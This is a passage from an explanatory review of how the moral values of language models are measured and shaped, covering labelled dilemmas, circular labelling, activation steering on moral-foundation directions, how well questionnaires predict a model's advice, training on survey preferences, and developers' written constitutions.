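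Some models' choices among Schwartz's values do form cycles, but these may depend on very few cases. Three models chose self-direction over conformity, conformity over stimulation, and stimulation over self-direction. In the last pair, they chose self-direction 20%, 40% and 40% of the time, which is possible with as few as five dilemmas. With five dilemmas, a model choosing at random would pick self-direction at most once about 19% of the time. Each pair of values is also compared in different dilemmas, so even someone with firm principles could produce a cycle if more was at stake in some dilemmas than in others.

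### How good are the labels on the dilemmas?

Twelve graduate students checked the labels on 120 of the dilemmas, with three students judging each one. They accepted 80.3% of the foundation labels and 83.5% of the Schwartz labels. These rates are high enough to detect large differences, such as the models choosing care over loyalty 81% of the time, but are less reassuring for close results like care against fairness. As in ValuePrism, the human reviewers only approved or rejected labels that models had suggested.

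The voting rule also seems to have sometimes failed. In Wu and colleagues' example of the labelling, two of the three models labelled one choice as care, but the final label is liberty. All ten final labels in that example match those of GPT-4o-mini, including two on which all three models disagreed.

The wallet example shows another problem with requiring one foundation per choice. Keeping the money is mainly self-interest, which isn't a moral foundation, but the labelling models still had to pick one. When a model under test returns the wallet, it appears to reject that foundation. This may partly explain why liberty, the second most common label, has negative scores. A scheme that allowed several labels, or marked a choice as serving only the person making it, would avoid the problem.

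### When the same models write the labels and take the test

An evaluation is circular if a model's own judgements help determine what its score means. Suppose the options are to tell a seriously ill friend the truth or to stay silent, as the friend's family has asked. Either could count as care. Model A favours telling the friend and model B favours silence, and each labels the option it favours as "care" and the other as "loyalty".

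| Model that wrote the labels | Model under test | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Care |
| B | B | Care |
| A | B | Loyalty |
| B | A | Loyalty |

Two models, A and B, can make opposite choices and both seem to put care first if each model's choices are interpreted using its own labels. If A's labels are used for both, B seems to put loyalty first, but this may only mean that the models differ on what care requires.

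The staircase dilemmas have some of this circularity. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus helped label the dilemmas and were among the nine models tested. GPT-4o, which wrote the dilemmas, was also tested, and its smaller version was the third labeller. Requiring two votes for a label limits the influence of any one model. Models that had no part in the labelling, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3, also favoured care, so the result doesn't depend on models being tested on their own labels. But all these models learned from similar text and may have learned the same notion of care, so labels from people would be a better safeguard than labels from more models.

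### Moral foundations inside language models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used human labels in this way. The study tested whether 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters represent the foundations internally or only produce text that sounds moral.

As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues recorded the activations for about 200 short descriptions of violations of each foundation, and for a similar number of breaches of social norms. GPT-5 mini wrote many of the descriptions and human experts reviewed them. For each foundation $k$, the researchers subtracted the average activations for other descriptions from the average for that foundation:

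$$v_k = \bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}.$$

The result is a direction $v_k$ in the space of activations. After scaling $v_k$ to length 1, researchers could score any new text by $v_k \cdot h$, which is how far the text's activations $h$ point in that direction.

A direction built this way might pick up only the style of the descriptions, so the researchers tested the directions on comments from the Reddit corpus by Trager and colleagues, using the human labels only to group the comments. They kept only comments with a single label and confident annotations. This makes the test clearer but leaves out comments that express several foundations.

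The sample included seven base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In all 35 pairings of a base model with one of the five foundations, moral content scored higher than a baseline for social norms. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen moral text would score above a baseline text about 55% of the time in the weakest case and 69% in the strongest. These figures come from the layer with the largest gap in each model, so they somewhat overstate the gap.

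These patterns were present before the models were trained to act as assistants, but that training changed them. It widened the gap for care in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in a similarly sized Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues argue that the results support moral pluralism over the theory that all morality is about harm. The 35 comparisons are weak evidence for this, because a single sense of harm could also distinguish moral violations from breaches of social norms. The researchers also compared the foundations with one another, which is more relevant. But posts about authority differ in topic from posts about care, so the objection to the brain scans applies here too.

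The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features. Some make sense. Care, for example, has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others have little to do with morality. One feature labelled "authority" responds to job titles like "assistant professor", and one labelled "care" responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. GPT-5.1 suggested these labels and people approved them.

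To test whether the directions affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations as it answered the revised moral foundations questionnaire:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_k.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should raise the model's score for that foundation and a negative one should lower it. The score changed this way, and nearly linearly, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, again using the best layer for each. The directions therefore influence questionnaire answers. Whether they would also influence the model's advice to a user depends on how closely its advice is related to its questionnaire answers.

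### Do questionnaire scores predict a model's advice?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the original moral foundations questionnaire and questionnaires on sexism and racism, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks.

For morality, the models had to give advice on 227 dilemmas. Those about care, fairness and loyalty came from *DailyDilemmas*, and GPT-4o adapted the rest from Reddit posts. GPT-4o also judged whether each piece of advice favoured the foundation in question. Jung and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o itself, so that it wouldn't judge its own answers. They found that its judgements matched human ones on 88 of 100 answers.

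For all five foundations, the correlation between a model's questionnaire score and how often its advice favoured that foundation was either weakly positive or negative. If the questionnaire worked, models that scored high on purity, for example, would tend to give advice that favours purity. The table shows how often advice from 16 of the models favoured each foundation.

| Foundation | Number of dilemmas | Lowest model | Highest model |
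|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 23% | 34% |
| Purity | 44 | 39% | 57% |
| Fairness | 43 | 59% | 71% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32% | 46% |
| Care | 37 | 44% | 64% |

The models gave fairly similar advice, which left few differences for the questionnaire to predict. With 16 models, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The study does not support using the questionnaire to predict advice, but for these two reasons it could have missed a moderate relationship.

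Some of the mismatch may come from the labels on the dilemmas. In one, John must decide whether to have his dog put down after it bit a child. Advice to spare the dog counts against care, although it could come from care for the dog. Plural labels would show care on both sides. A model that scores high on the care questionnaire could advise John to spare the dog out of compassion, and appear inconsistent only because the dilemma has one label.

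The results for sexism and racism are harder to explain away. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its reference letters for women often used words like "warm". In several model families, the larger models had lower racism scores but showed more bias when recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. These mismatches may arise because a blunt question about women or race triggers the caution that developers train into models, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

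Models' questionnaire answers also change for trivial reasons. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the moral questionnaire, models gave the same answer between 40% and 72% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is random variation between runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62% of answers stayed the same when the order changed, and only slightly more, 67%, when a colon became a question mark.

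This weakens the claim that Yu and colleagues found a way to control moral behaviour, because they measured the effect of their directions with questionnaires. A stronger test would add the care direction and then ask for advice on labelled dilemmas. Such dilemmas are closer than questionnaires to what users ask, although a forced choice between A and B, as in the staircase dilemmas, still differs from advice in a conversation.

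### Survey answers as an alternative to labels

Researchers who want a model to reflect a particular group's values may not need value labels. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which has representative samples from 92 countries. The dataset covers 100 people from each of 20 countries and, despite its name, doesn't contain plural labels.

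The dataset uses survey questions about how people should live and leaves out those about facts or personal habits. For each respondent and group of questions, one of three language models wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one answer the respondent would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents. The preferred answer advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. The full dataset has about 500,000 such examples.

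Agarwal and colleagues then trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five countries. Their method, direct preference optimisation, lowers

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give them, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training favours one answer over the other. Like the pleasantness rankings in ETHICS, this teaches the model which of two texts should score higher without naming the value behind the difference.

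The researchers tested the trained models on 900 dilemmas about nine cultural values, such as concern for the future and acceptance of unequal power. GPT-5 mini scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average scores with those from an earlier survey of managers in each country. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

One of their comparisons roughly tests labels against examples. Instead of training the model, they gave it the country's scores on the same nine values, with a short definition of each. This often did no better than giving it no information about the country, even though the prompt contained the same scores the test checked for. The named values were less useful to this model than examples of preferred answers, though a stronger model might make better use of them.

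The evaluation is partly circular, because GPT-5 mini helped write the training data and also scored the results. Two other judges agreed closely with its scores, but one, DeepSeek-v3.2, had also written some of the data, and the other came from the same developer as GPT-5 mini. The risk of bias is smaller than if the judge had picked the better answer, because a higher score helps only if it brings the model closer to the country's average.

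In a blind comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer over the original model's as more typical of their country with a probability of 0.66, though the result for Brazil alone wasn't significant. The researchers had selected dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the difference would probably be less obvious in ordinary use.

The five trained models also remained very similar, with an average difference between them of only about 18% of the average difference between the countries. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that suits all five countries rather than from learning what is distinctive about each. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's averages, and the Japanese model against India's, would help to show how much of the improvement comes from this shared shift.

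Survey answers have an advantage over GPT-4's labels in ValuePrism because they come from identifiable groups of people. But the training examples show which answer someone would prefer without listing the considerations on each side. They also reproduce views that many people would consider unjust. If a survey respondent thinks men have more right to a job than women, the preferred answer argues for that view. Plural labels could instead record that tradition supports the view and equality opposes it, without endorsing either side.

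### Values written as prose

Developers also state values in documents for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, has five broad values, including honesty and care, and explains why it relies more on judgement in cases its instructions don't cover.

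These documents suggest that both companies think reasons can guide a capable model better than a list of principles alone. Labelled data may still have a use in training, since a document about how a model should behave needn't describe all the data its developer uses. The documents also can't show whether a model follows them. Chiu and colleagues used their labelled dilemmas to compare models' choices with earlier guidance from both companies, and researchers could do the same with the new documents. In the white lie example, labels can show whether a model put honesty or care first, but testers would have to work out from the document which it should have put first.
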